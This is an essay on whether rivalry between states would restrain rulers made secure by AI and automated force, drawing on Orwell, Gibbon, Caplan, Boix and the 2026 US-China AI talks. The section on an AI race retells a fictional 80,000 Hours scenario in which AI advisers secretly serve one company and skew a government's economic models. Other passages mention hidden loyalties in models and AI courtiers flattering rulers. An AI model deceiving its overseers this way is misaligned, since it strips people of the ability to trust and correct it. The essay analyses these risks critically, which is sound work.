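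Orwell's argument is weakest on revolt. A ruler cannot drop an atomic bomb on a rebellious district of his own capital without destroying much of what he rules, so he still needs police and soldiers. A drone can kill one protester and leave the street intact, so the argument fits automated force better than it fits the bomb, provided that automated force is expensive. A single drone is cheap, which by Orwell's rule should help rebels. But he added that a simple weapon helps the weak only while there is no answer to it, and a state with data centers, jammers and a million drones might have such an answer.

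### The superstates and James Burnham

Orwell took his map of the world from James Burnham, an American political theorist. In *The road from Eton College*, Flewers (2025) counts Burnham as a major influence on Orwell. Orwell summarized Burnham's 1941 book, *The Managerial Revolution*, five years later in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*. In Orwell's summary, Burnham predicted that executives, technicians, bureaucrats and soldiers would replace the capitalists and rule from superstates built around the industrial centers of Europe, Asia and America. The superstates would fight over the rest of the world but probably could not conquer one another completely. Inside each, a talented few would rule a mass of semi-slaves.

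*Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) has the same three blocs, which Orwell named Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia. Even two of them together cannot defeat the third. Their rulers stopped using atomic bombs after seeing that a few more would destroy everything, including their own power, and since then the blocs have fought endless small wars at their edges. These wars destroy goods that would otherwise make ordinary people comfortable and harder to rule. Orwell writes that the three states prop each other up like sheaves of corn. Their rulers don't need a treaty to do this, because each benefits at home from having enemies.

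Orwell had already identified another way a standoff could hurt the people living under it. In a 1944 letter, included in the IEA's *You do not exist* (2024), he wrote that Hitler could lie about who had started the war but could not make two and two equal five, because his gunners had to hit their targets. In a world of superstates "unable to conquer one another", a ruler could make even arithmetic false. The fear of losing a war forces a government to respect some facts, and secure parity would remove that fear. Orwell later blamed Germany's defeat largely on its attack on the Soviet Union while Britain was still fighting, a blunder he thought more likely where public opinion has no power. A regime that nobody could invade might survive many such blunders while its subjects suffered the consequences.

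### What the forecast got wrong

The great powers have avoided the kind of war that Orwell expected the bomb to end. Most of his other predictions were wrong. The United States did not become an oligarchy of the kind he described, West Germany and Japan became democracies, and the blocs traded with one another. Algeria won its independence in 1962, two years after France had tested its first atomic bomb.

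The Soviet Union collapsed despite having tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) points out that Orwell's essay did not anticipate this. Warheads could not disperse a crowd, and when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in October 1989, the East German security forces let them pass. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow could not get their special forces to storm the Russian parliament. Automation would remove the need for troops willing to use force. But that was not the only obstacle to keeping power. The Soviet economy was failing, and Mikhail Gorbachev had chosen reform and declined to rescue the governments of Eastern Europe. Rulers with robots might make similar choices, although they would be under less pressure to.

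By 1946 Orwell himself doubted that the slave empires would last. He predicted that the Soviet regime would either democratize or perish, because slavery was "no longer a stable basis for human society". He reasoned partly that machines had removed the practical need for a class of drudges. But a ruler whose machines do the work may not need free citizens either.

Orwell's criticism of Burnham's method has lasted better. Burnham had predicted that Germany would win the war, that it would not attack the Soviet Union until it had beaten Britain, and that the Soviet Union would lose. By early 1945 he thought the Soviets might conquer all of Eurasia. Orwell noticed that each time, Burnham had predicted that whatever was happening as he wrote would continue. Predictions of permanent rule by machines could go wrong in the same way.

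### When a ruler would help a rival's subjects

If a revolt breaks out in Borland, Arden's rulers can ignore it, help the rebels, or help Borland's rulers put it down. Suppose that by spending $k$ they can change the revolt's chance of success by $d$, up or down. They would gain $W$ from the fall of their rivals. But a successful revolt might also spread to Arden, with probability $s$, and cost them their own rule, which is worth $L$ to them. They help the rebels if

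$$d\,(W-sL)>k,$$

and they help Borland's rulers if

$$d\,(sL-W)>k.$$

If neither is true, they do nothing. Let $W$ be 10, $L$ be 100, $d$ be 0.2 and $k$ be 0.5. If the revolt has a 2% chance of spreading, its success is worth 8 to Arden's rulers, so they help the rebels. At 10%, it is worth nothing, and they stay out. At 20%, it is worth −10, and they send help to their rivals. $W$ can also be negative, for example if the fall of Borland's rulers would send millions of refugees into Arden.

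Borland could retaliate by arming rebels in Arden. Suppose Arden gains $g$ by stirring up Borland's people once, after which each side does this to the other in every later round and Arden loses $h$ each time. If $\delta$ is how much Arden's rulers value each round compared with the one before it, they hold back when

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,h\ \ge\ g.$$

With $g=3$ and $h=1$, the elites hold back if $\delta$ is at least 0.75. This is tacit collusion, because each elite leaves the other's subjects alone in return for the same favor. If Arden's rulers would have done nothing anyway, their restraint is indifference. People in Borland get no help in either case, so they could hardly tell collusion from indifference.

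If both countries fully automated their police, both elites would move toward indifference. When a revolt cannot succeed, $d$ is close to zero and helping either side wastes money. If Arden automated first, however, its rulers would have little to fear from contagion or retaliation, while Borland's people could still overthrow theirs. Borland's people would then have their best chance of foreign help, though it would come from an elite that had just made itself safe from its own population.

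### Rulers who rescued other rulers

In 1815 the monarchs of Russia, Austria and Prussia founded the Holy Alliance, whose name came to mean monarchs helping one another against revolution. Uprisings in 1820 forced the kings of Spain and Naples to accept constitutions. The three eastern monarchies declared they might use force to reverse such revolutions. Austrian troops ended constitutional government in Naples in March 1821 and helped defeat rebels in Piedmont the next month. In 1823 France invaded Spain and restored its king's absolute power, though Britain refused to join in.

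Russia went further in 1849, when it sent nearly 200,000 soldiers to help Austria defeat the Hungarian revolution. Polish exiles were commanding Hungarian troops, and Tsar Nicholas I feared that the revolt would spread to his own Polish subjects. In the model's terms, $sL$ was large. The two empires remained rivals, and a few years later, during the Crimean War, Austria threatened to join Russia's enemies. Rulers can evidently compete for territory and still help each other against their subjects.

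The same monarchies sometimes helped rebels. Tsar Alexander I condemned the Greek revolt against the Ottoman sultan in 1821, but in 1827 Russia joined Britain and France in destroying the sultan's fleet at Navarino. Russia stood to gain a great deal from a weaker Ottoman Empire. Its rulers may also have thought that a Christian revolt against a Muslim ruler was unlikely to encourage Russian peasants to rebel.

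Fear of contagion may also explain why Saudi Arabia sent about 1,000 soldiers across the causeway to Bahrain in March 2011, when mass protests there, mostly by members of the Shia majority, threatened the Sunni monarchy. Many Saudi Shia live in the oil-producing province on the Saudi side of the causeway, and some of them were protesting too. The United Arab Emirates also sent about 500 police to Bahrain. The foreign forces mainly guarded important sites, while Bahrain's own forces cleared the protesters' camp.

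In January 2022 a protest over fuel prices in Kazakhstan turned into nationwide unrest. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev asked for help from a Russian-led military alliance, which sent about 2,500 troops. They guarded airports and government buildings and began to leave a week later. China's president, Xi Jinping, also publicly supported Tokayev, although China competes with Russia for influence in Central Asia. That June, Tokayev sat beside Vladimir Putin in St. Petersburg and refused to recognize the breakaway states that Russia had recognized in eastern Ukraine.

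Both interventions involved few troops. The troops probably helped most by showing local soldiers and police, who had to decide whether to obey, that the ruler had powerful friends. A ruler with robot police would need that signal much less. Saudi Arabia and Russia were also rescuing weaker allies, so Bahrain and Kazakhstan are better evidence about the fear of contagion than about rivals of equal strength. China's support for Tokayev is closer to the evidence required for the objection, but it was only verbal.

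Statistical studies also link the survival of autocracies to their ties with other autocracies. In *Clubs of Autocrats* (2022), Maria Debre found that authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010 were more likely to survive unrest and dissent if they belonged to regional organizations with more autocratic members, but no more likely to survive military coups. Debre suggests that this may be because coups are less likely to spread to other members. In *Ties to the Rest* (2017), Oisín Tansey, Kevin Koehler and Alexander Schmotz found that autocracies with closer links to other autocracies lasted longer, and that the strength of such links helped to explain which rulers Saudi Arabia supported after the Arab Spring.

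Neither study measures how often one autocracy helps another. This would be hard to count, because police forces share files on exiles in secret and governments rarely announce that they have declined to help. Regimes that join the same organizations may also share traits that would keep them in power without any help.

### North Korea

North Korea comes closest to the world that Orwell feared. The country had enough artillery to devastate Seoul long before it first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and nobody has tried to invade it since the Korean War. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, through a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

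Other countries have taken all three attitudes toward North Korea's people. South Korea, which claims the whole peninsula, has used loudspeakers to send news and pop music across the border, though a new government in Seoul switched them off in June 2025 to reduce tension. China accounts for nearly all of North Korea's trade and sends escapees back, partly because a collapse could bring refugees, and perhaps American troops, to its border. $W$ is therefore negative for China, which can have reason to keep the Kims in power without liking them. Most other countries condemn the regime and do little else.

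But safety from invasion does not by itself produce a regime like this. Britain, France, India and the United States also have nuclear weapons, and their voters can remove their governments. North Korea was a dictatorship before it had nuclear weapons. The Kims also depend on more than a million soldiers and many informers, and have to keep enough of them fed and loyal, since nuclear deterrence does not protect the family from its own army.

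### Outsiders who toppled or restrained a tyrant

In 1979 Tanzania drove out Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, and Vietnam ended the rule of the Khmer Rouge, who had killed between one and a half and two million Cambodians. Both regimes had attacked their neighbors first, and neither could threaten devastating retaliation. China responded to the Khmer Rouge's overthrow by invading northern Vietnam, and the United States joined China in supporting the Khmer Rouge's bid to keep Cambodia's seat at the United Nations. Vietnam installed a far less murderous one-party government in Cambodia, while Uganda soon fell into civil war.

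Outsiders have been much more careful against a nuclear power. American-funded radio encouraged the Hungarians who rose against Soviet control in 1956, but the United States did not send troops when Soviet tanks returned to Budapest. Washington did not hold back out of respect for other governments' control of their people. Lindsey O'Rourke, in *Covert Regime Change* (2018), counted 64 covert and six overt American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War. Early attempts to support rebels inside the Soviet bloc, as in Albania, failed. Some targets elsewhere were elected governments, so interfering in a country is often very different from helping its people.

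Diplomacy achieved a little more. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union got Western acceptance of Europe's postwar borders and in return signed promises about human rights. Dissidents in Moscow formed a group to report violations, as others did in Eastern Europe. Arrests and exile had ended the Moscow group by 1982, and historians disagree about how much Helsinki contributed to what happened in 1989. Still, two blocs that could not conquer each other had signed a document their subjects could use. Western governments had some reason to ask for these promises because their voters included emigrants from the East and people who cared about the dissidents, whereas Arden's ten rulers would have no such voters.

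### The American–Chinese talks on AI

On September 25, 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

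The dialogue has since grown, at least by officials' accounts. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

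If the agreement holds, it could make an accidental war less likely, but it would do little to stop rulers from dominating their own subjects. The rule as Bessent stated it requires only one human, so Arden's ten rulers could comply by giving the order themselves. It also covers military operations but not the police. To protect subjects, the rule would have to require the participation of many people who were free to refuse, and apply to forces used at home.

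The other parts could either protect citizens from their governments or weaken them. Better tests might restrain a would-be dictator by exposing a hidden loyalty that an executive had built into a model. The same officials could also agree to keep strong models away from the public, for sound reasons such as preventing biological attacks, and this would widen the gap between what governments and citizens can do. Incident reports would help prevent accidents, but the two governments could choose to classify a tool for evading censorship as an incident. They have announced nothing of this kind.

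The joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to in Shenzhen on the same day has a clause, unrelated to AI, that looks more like mutual protection. The full text, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), calls respect for the immunities of state officials "of paramount importance" and warns the International Criminal Court against abusing its jurisdiction. The court has issued an arrest warrant for Putin over the war in Ukraine, which the declaration does not mention, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from the historic summit between Trump, Xi and Putin* (2026). The clause favors officials over the people they might harm, at home or abroad.

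It may change very little in practice. None of the three countries belongs to the court, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a joint declaration with Russia in 2025 that already asserted such immunity. Before the meeting, smaller countries feared that the three men would divide the world into spheres of influence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). NDTV's *Historic Trump-Xi-Putin Summit Ends With Symbolism, No Substance* found no actionable plan, and judged that what the three agreed to was either something they already did or too vague to matter.

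The United States and China also kept competing. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips on November 16, three days before the summit, and that Beijing objected. That is evidence against a cartel in AI, but not strong evidence that the two countries care about each other's citizens, since Russia and Austria were also rivals.

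The United States, unlike China, still holds elections that can change its government, and Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterms. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An understanding that depends on two men may not last after either leaves office. Later agreements would be easier to classify as collusion or restraint if they dealt with how each government uses force at home. A deal to exchange surveillance data on each other's exiles would be collusion, and limits on robot police that foreign inspectors could check would be restraint.

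## Whether competition between states loosens or tightens rule at home

Borland's rulers can affect life in Arden without caring about anybody who lives there. If they treat their own people better, some of Arden's people will try to move to Borland, and others will want the same treatment at home. If Borland builds more robots, Arden's rulers will have to keep up. They might give engineers and scientists more freedom, or they might spend less on everyone else and arrest those who complain. The hopeful reply's fourth premise, that rivalry restrains rulers at home, is true only if the first response prevails.

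### Gibbon on having somewhere to flee

In 1776, in the first volume of his history of the Roman Empire, Edward Gibbon gave the classic argument for a world of many states. He argued that a modern tyrant who met no resistance from his conscience or his people would still be restrained a little by other rulers' example and criticism, his allies' advice and his fear of enemies. A man he persecuted could cross a border and find safety, a new career and perhaps a chance of revenge. The Roman world, by contrast, was "a safe and dreary prison" for the emperors' enemies. Beyond its frontiers lay oceans, deserts, hostile tribes, and dependent kings who would gladly hand back a fugitive to please the emperor.

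In *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West*, Gibbon counted twelve kingdoms and three republics in the Europe of his day and thought that fear and shame kept their rulers from the worst abuses. He had some evidence that rulers felt shame, since Louis XVI of France, who read English books, took offense at a passage that seemed to compare him to two feeble Roman emperors, although Gibbon had written it before Louis was king. Liberty Fund (2026) notes that Gibbon seems to have drafted these observations at the very start of his research, which later led him to more complicated views.

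The rival kingdoms that Gibbon praised shipped tens of thousands of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic every year. Their rivalry did not stop this trade, but it sometimes gave slaves somewhere to escape to. In 1693 the king of Spain offered freedom to slaves who escaped from the English colonies to Spanish Florida and became Catholics. Florida was short of soldiers, and in 1740 some of the men who had escaped there helped defend it against a British attack.

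An unfree country can also be a refuge. In 2013 Russia took in Edward Snowden, who had revealed the American government's mass surveillance. *Edward Gibbon on the Snowden Affair* (2013), a post on the blog IR Folks from Times Past, treats this as an example of Gibbon's argument, since an unjust but independent government protected a man from his own government. But a farm worker who fled Arden would have less to offer a host than Snowden, whose presence embarrassed Washington, or the Florida runaways, who could fight.

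Emigration restrains a ruler only if he minds losing the people who leave, and even then he may lock them in instead of easing his rule. About three million people, many of them young and skilled, had left East Germany by 1961, and the government responded by building the Berlin Wall. In 1980 Fidel Castro was glad to let about 125,000 Cubans sail to Florida, which rid him of many opponents. Neither government ruled more gently as a result of the departures.

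In an essay for the Cato Institute, the law professor Ilya Somin makes a better case for emigration. Governments compete for businesses and skilled workers, which limits how heavily they can tax and regulate. A person who moves also decides which government to live under, whereas a single vote almost never decides an election. Emigration works best for people another country wants to admit.

### Caplan on why dictators' heirs lose faith

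In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that rival states matter mostly through their effect on a regime's own future leaders. He calls a regime totalitarian if it tries to remake its people through an official ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the media and the economy. Caplan rejects the usual view that the Soviet Union and Mao's China stopped being totalitarian because their economies failed. He argues that both regimes were most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that conditions were comparatively good when reform began.

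In Caplan's view, Soviet and Chinese rule loosened because the leaders changed. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave laborers, Deng Xiaoping brought back private farming in all but name, and Gorbachev began modest reforms that he then could not control. Caplan blames the leaders' loss of faith mainly on the existence of freer countries. Senior officials were the most likely to travel, and they could see that foreigners were richer and happier. Gorbachev toured Canadian farms in 1983, two years before he took power.

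A totalitarian party could keep its future leaders at home, as Albania did under communism, so that they don't see too much of the outside world. But it would then miss foreign ideas and technology, and its army might fall so far behind that neighboring states could remove the party from power at little risk.

North Korea has so far avoided both dangers. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland but kept the system, and his nuclear weapons make the country dangerous to invade however poor it is. This is a problem for the hopeful reply. If the second premise is true and no state can conquer another, a regime can safely fall behind its rivals, which removes one of the pressures behind the fourth premise.

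Seeing a better life abroad does not always demoralize ordinary people either. Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009) compared East Germans who could watch West German television shortly before the Berlin Wall fell with those around Dresden, where the signal did not reach. Those who could watch were more satisfied with the East German regime, apparently because the television entertained them. The study gives reason not to assume that news of a better life weakens a dictator, though Caplan could reply that his theory concerns party leaders.

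Caplan says explicitly that his mechanism requires a freer rival. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, like the one Orwell imagined, would also be stable, because officials who traveled would see the same misery everywhere and each regime would have to keep up only with other stagnant regimes. A larger number of countries would make this world less stable, since one of them might liberalize and make the others look bad.

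As Caplan notes, many ordinary dictatorships provide reasonable prosperity, so they can let people travel and trade without losing their loyalty. Arden's rulers could do the same. If their robots kept fifty million people comfortable and powerless, visiting Borland might not trouble anyone's conscience.

The extreme case is a world government, with no other states outside it. Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian one will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5%. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. He admits that these figures are guesswork. On Econlib (2008), he warned that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes could be preparing the way for a worse catastrophe.

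Somin adds that even a small yearly risk becomes large over time. Suppose a democratic world government had a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. The chance of this happening within a century would be

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

If ten democracies each faced the same 63% risk, and none ever recovered, the chance of losing all ten would be $0.63^{10}$, or about 1%. That calculation assumes that one country's collapse doesn't make others more likely, but in the past it has. A breakthrough in automated policing would also become available to aspiring dictators in all ten countries at about the same time.

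AI could weaken Caplan's mechanism in two other ways. Nick Bostrom suggested to him that a country with a breakthrough in AI might subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thought this very unlikely, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough before the country could use it to transform world politics. AI might also remove the need for heirs. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that AI systems do not die, so a ruler could leave his government to machines that would preserve it unchanged. Contact with other countries, such as a visit to a Canadian farm, could not change how such a successor governed.

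### The garrison state

Foreign danger can strengthen a ruler at home. In "The Garrison State" (1941), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell predicted that constant preparation for war might bring "specialists on violence" to power. Because bombers had made every city a target, he expected governments to treat the whole population as part of the war effort, with compulsory work, heavy propaganda, and plebiscites in place of elections. But he also expected the rulers to reduce the largest differences in income, to keep up the morale of people who worked in arms factories and faced bombing. If robots did the work, the rulers of a garrison state would have less reason to share wealth with the population.

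Parts of Lasswell's forecast have come true in democracies. In 1942 the American government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens. Secrecy kept information from even senior politicians. Harry Truman led the Senate's investigation of military spending during the war, but he learned the details of the atomic bomb only after he became president. The bomb also concentrated command in the president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent.

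The United States did not become a garrison state, even though it spent about a tenth of its output on defense in the 1950s. In a 2000 book, Aaron Friedberg attributed this to Americans' distrust of strong government and to institutions that let opponents block higher taxes and central planning. When Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back.

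The evidence that rivalry tightens rule at home is stronger when the threat is to a country's territory. Douglas Gibler has found that opposition parties tend to rally behind a leader when another state threatens the homeland, and that leaders use this support to weaken the institutions that could later block them. In *The Territorial Peace* (2012), he argues that countries settle their borders before they become democratic, because settled borders remove the need for large armies and centralized rule. Democracies may also find it easier to settle borders, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Gibler and Jaroslav Tir tried to separate them by studying peaceful transfers of territory, and found that transitions to democracy tended to follow.

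South Korea and Taiwan are important exceptions. Both became democracies between 1987 and 1996, while a hostile neighbor claimed all of their territory. Both also depended on American protection and had a growing class of educated workers, so a dictator could not use the foreign threat to justify ignoring the United States and those workers.

A race to build better AI does not directly threaten any state's borders, so Gibler's findings apply to it only to the extent that people believe the loser would be at the winner's mercy. American and Chinese leaders who want more power at home have a reason to encourage that belief.

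### How the great powers' rivalry affected democracy elsewhere

In 1816 about 5% of states were democracies, according to Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward in *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization*. By the end of the 1990s, democracies outnumbered autocracies. The share rose in waves, with losses in between, and several political scientists attribute these waves to changes among the great powers.

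Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, used data on sovereign countries from the early nineteenth century to 2000. He argues that a great power ruled as a dictatorship prefers the weaker states that depend on it to be dictatorships too, because an elected government might break the alliance, and a free client state might inspire the great power's own subjects.

A democratic great power generally prefers democratic clients. But if it has a rival, it may fear that an election or revolution in a poor country will bring that country over to the rival's side. Boix uses this to explain why the United States supported dictators in Latin America and South Asia during the Cold War but favored democracy in richer countries. In South Korea's crisis of 1979–80, the United States preferred to keep the existing regime. By 1987, after years of growth in South Korea, it strongly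 supported the move to democracy.

If Boix is right, one dominant democracy is better for freedom in weaker states than a contest between two blocs. From 1960 to 1990, the share of countries that were democracies fluctuated between 30% and 40%. Of the 53 countries that were democracies in 1960, 45 were also democracies in 1990, and 54 of the 70 non-democracies were still not democratic. After the Soviet Union collapsed and the United States had no equal, the share of democracies rose to almost two-thirds by the end of the century. Boix finds that the share was lowest when authoritarian powers such as the Holy Alliance controlled the international system.

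The Cold War may also have raised the level of wealth at which countries became democratic. Between 1850 and 1940, 52% of countries with an income of more than \$3,500 a person were democracies. After 1945, democracies were a majority only above about \$5,500, although the later figure includes the 1990s, when the contest was over. (Both amounts are in 1996 dollars.)

Haggard and Kaufman (2016) give a similar account in *Democratization During the Third Wave*. Military and one-party dictatorships had used the rivalry between the superpowers to get support, because each superpower had reason to pay a dictator who could threaten to change sides. The end of that rivalry led indirectly to transitions to democracy.

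This evidence contradicts the simple view that more rivalry means more freedom, but it doesn't justify letting one power dominate the world. The dominant power in the 1990s was a democracy, and much of the increase came from countries that Moscow had controlled and then let go. The evidence also concerns smaller countries, so it is little help in judging how the rivalry affected people inside the United States or the Soviet Union.

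Statistical tests in Seva Gunitsky's *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) link sudden changes in the balance of power to waves of democracy, but also to waves of fascism and communism. A rising power can impose its system on others, reward those who adopt it, or impress them. Democracy spread after the First World War, fascism spread when Germany recovered from the Depression while the democracies struggled, and both democracy and communism spread after 1945. In other work, Gunitsky tries to explain why these waves tend to be partly or completely reversed. Colin J. Beck, studying five centuries of European history, found that waves of revolution were more common when a leading power was in decline.

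On this evidence, governments copy countries that seem to be winning. If an automated dictatorship pulled ahead in AI, it could influence other countries the way Western prosperity influenced Soviet officials.

A rival's example can also help people when the rival is less free than their own state. In *Reforming to Survive* (2022), Magnus Rasmussen and Carl Henrik Knutsen studied how elites in other countries reacted to the Russian Revolution of 1917. They used invitations to the Communist International's founding congress in 1919 as a sign of where revolution seemed most likely, and found that governments facing a greater threat expanded social policies more. In Norway, where they examined politicians' reasoning, parliament introduced the eight-hour day in 1919.

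Caplan's mechanism cannot explain the Norwegian reforms, because the Soviet Union was a dictatorship. Norwegian politicians conceded the reforms because they feared that Norwegian workers would copy the Russians, not because a visit to Moscow had made them lose faith in their own system. A foreign revolution frightens a ruler only if his own subjects could also revolt, and Arden's subjects could not if robots policed the streets.

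### When a free population no longer adds to a state's strength

Gibbon thought that barbarians could not conquer Europe again because they would first have to become civilized. Cannon and fortifications required mathematics, chemistry and engineering, and he expected a country that mastered these to improve in other ways too, as Russia had. His argument assumes that military strength depends on what people know and do.

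A simple calculation shows how automation could break this connection. Suppose that people produce a share $s$ of a country's output and machines produce the rest. Freedom raises what the people produce by a fraction $g$, because they can choose their work, start companies and criticize bad management. It also costs a fraction $c$ of total output, since free people vote for pensions, object to data centers near their homes and take time to consult. Freedom makes the country stronger if

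$$gs>c.$$

If $g$ is 25% and $c$ is 5%, a free country is stronger than an unfree one as long as people produce more than a fifth of its output. If their share falls to 4%, freedom adds 1% to output and costs 5%. Rulers who care only about keeping up with their rivals would then do better without freedom. If this slowed the free country's growth by four percentage points every year, it would have less than half its rival's output after about twenty years.

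In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make the wider argument that once states no longer depend on their citizens, a state that still puts its citizens first may lose ground to others. Ministers could give up one protection after another to keep up with a foreign rival that had already done so, without anyone planning a coup. Kulveit and his coauthors think that even the elites might eventually lose control to the machines.

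This argument is strong on what motivates rulers, but it may underestimate how freedom helps a country use its machines. Totalitarian regimes are bad at noticing disasters because people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, a failure that Caplan attributes partly to this fear and partly to the concentration of power in one man. A million robots sent to the wrong place are also useless. If better decisions raise everything the country produces by a fraction $e$, the condition becomes

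$$gs+e>c.$$

With $c$ at 5%, freedom would still pay if $e$ were more than 5%, even if people produced nothing.

The size of $e$ is therefore crucial, but nobody knows it. AI advisers might report bad news without fear, which would give a dictator some of the benefits of free speech. They might also learn to tell him what he wants to hear, as human courtiers do. In either case, Arden's rulers could let a few hundred scientists and advisers argue openly and keep everybody else quiet. Stalin built an atomic bomb quickly by making it his economy's top priority. Competition would restrain rulers on behalf of fifty million people only if it rewarded states for leaving all of them free.

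Rising income may also stop favoring democracy. In Boix's data, doubling a country's income moved it about 0.2 points toward democracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Much like Acemoglu and Robinson, he attributes this to changes that came with growth, such as more schooling and less inequality. Growth from robots owned by ten people might greatly raise income per person without reducing inequality or increasing schooling.

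Automation would also take away most of emigration's power to restrain rulers. Rulers who did not need workers would not mind if they left, and other countries would have no need to let them in. People the rulers did want to keep, such as dissidents with secrets, would find it harder to get out. Gibbon wrote that a fugitive in the Roman Empire could not hope to cross it undetected, and cheap AI surveillance could make the same true of an ordinary border.

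The pressure to govern harshly has limits too. A country with a secure nuclear deterrent might survive with half its rival's output, so its voters could choose freedom even if it meant lower output. The same deterrent would protect a dictator whose country fell behind. Competition would then affect both countries less, and how each treated its people would depend more on who already had power.

Some dictators also repress people because they feel insecure. *Extreme power concentration*, by 80,000 Hours, mentions the possibility that leaders whose power was completely safe would have no rational reason to censor people or torture dissidents, though they might do it from spite or fanaticism. 80,000 Hours does not find this very reassuring, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that a foreign enemy always makes a ruler kinder, since fear of spies and foreign-backed rebels gives him an excuse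 for censorship and torture.

### Why an AI race could put a few people in charge

Rivalry can tighten rule at home through secrecy and central command. Neither needs a large workforce, so automation would leave these effects mostly intact. An AI race could strengthen them by leading a government to merge its country's AI companies. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a fictional American company, Apex AI, which in 2029 builds an AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The American government fears that China will use its industrial strength to overtake the United States, so it puts all the country's AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives, in a program called Project Fortress.

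Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and also supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and controls most of the tax base. The president wants to stop Apex from merging with its main competitor, which would give the merged company 60% of the country's AI computing power. But the AI systems behind the council's economic models are subtly working for Apex. The models predict that blocking the merger would let China overtake, and the president's proposal fails.

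In the story, the race with China removes most of the competition at home. Fear of China first leads the government to merge the companies and later defeats the president's attempt to preserve some competition. By 2035 the executives have no need to seize the council openly, though they could.

There are serious arguments for a single project. A sole developer would be under less pressure to save time by neglecting safety, and fewer people would have access to a model that could help design biological weapons. It might also be easier to guard against theft. If five companies each had an independent 20% chance of losing their best model to spies, the chance of at least one theft would be

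$$1-0.8^5\approx 67\%.$$

A merged project would be safer if spies had less than a 67% chance of stealing from it. But they could focus all their efforts on one target, and a successful theft might give them everything.

The argument about safety applies fully only to a project with no competitor anywhere. If Washington merged the American companies, they would stop racing one another but would still be racing China. Beijing might see the merger as preparation for a bid for dominance and put more money into its own program. 80,000 Hours similarly says that concentration in general might reduce risk once it was complete but could make the struggle to get there more dangerous.

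In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively opposed a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. They were unsure whether a single project would reduce racing overall or improve security, but thought it would make an extreme concentration of power more likely. Several companies can compete for customers, offer the public access to strong models and expose one another's misconduct. A government that relies on a single project has no comparable outside expert to ask whether its AI has a hidden loyalty.

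Even if the companies stay separate, they might all cut corners, and one could still get far enough ahead to seize power. Stronger government oversight would make that harder, but 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it could also make it easier for officials to seize power. The organization suggests giving the most dangerous capabilities to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, so that no single group has far better AI than everyone meant to keep it in check. A merged project could also adopt this arrangement, if its leaders accepted it before they became powerful enough to refuse.

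The Manhattan Project shows that a democracy can take back control of a secret weapons program. In 1946 Congress passed a law that transferred the atomic program from the army to a civilian commission. The army needed Congress for money, and it could not have run the laboratories and factories without thousands of people who would probably have obeyed the law. The executives of Project Fortress would depend less on Congress and on human workers, because they would have their own revenue and hundreds of millions of AI workers.

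## Why rival elites have shared power with other classes

Under the hopeful reply's fourth premise, rivalry may also give the population an ally. Suppose one of Arden's ten rulers falls out with the other nine. He is sure to lose a struggle inside the ruling group, so he seeks a cross-class coalition by offering some of the fifty million people outside it a share of power in return for their help.

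If all ten rulers stayed united, they might still let people vote, either as a concession because they feared a revolt or because they thought it was right. Bhutan's monarchy came close to the second case when it introduced parliamentary elections in 2008, although many of its subjects said they preferred royal rule. In a coalition, by contrast, a rival who is losing shares power with people who can help. Real cases often mix these motives.

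### Cleisthenes and the Athenian people

In 508 BC two aristocrats, Cleisthenes and Isagoras, competed to lead Athens. Isagoras had more support in the aristocratic clubs and won the highest office. According to the historian Herodotus, Cleisthenes then brought the common people, whom he had previously ignored, into his faction. The Aristotelian *Constitution of the Athenians* adds that he promised them control of the state.

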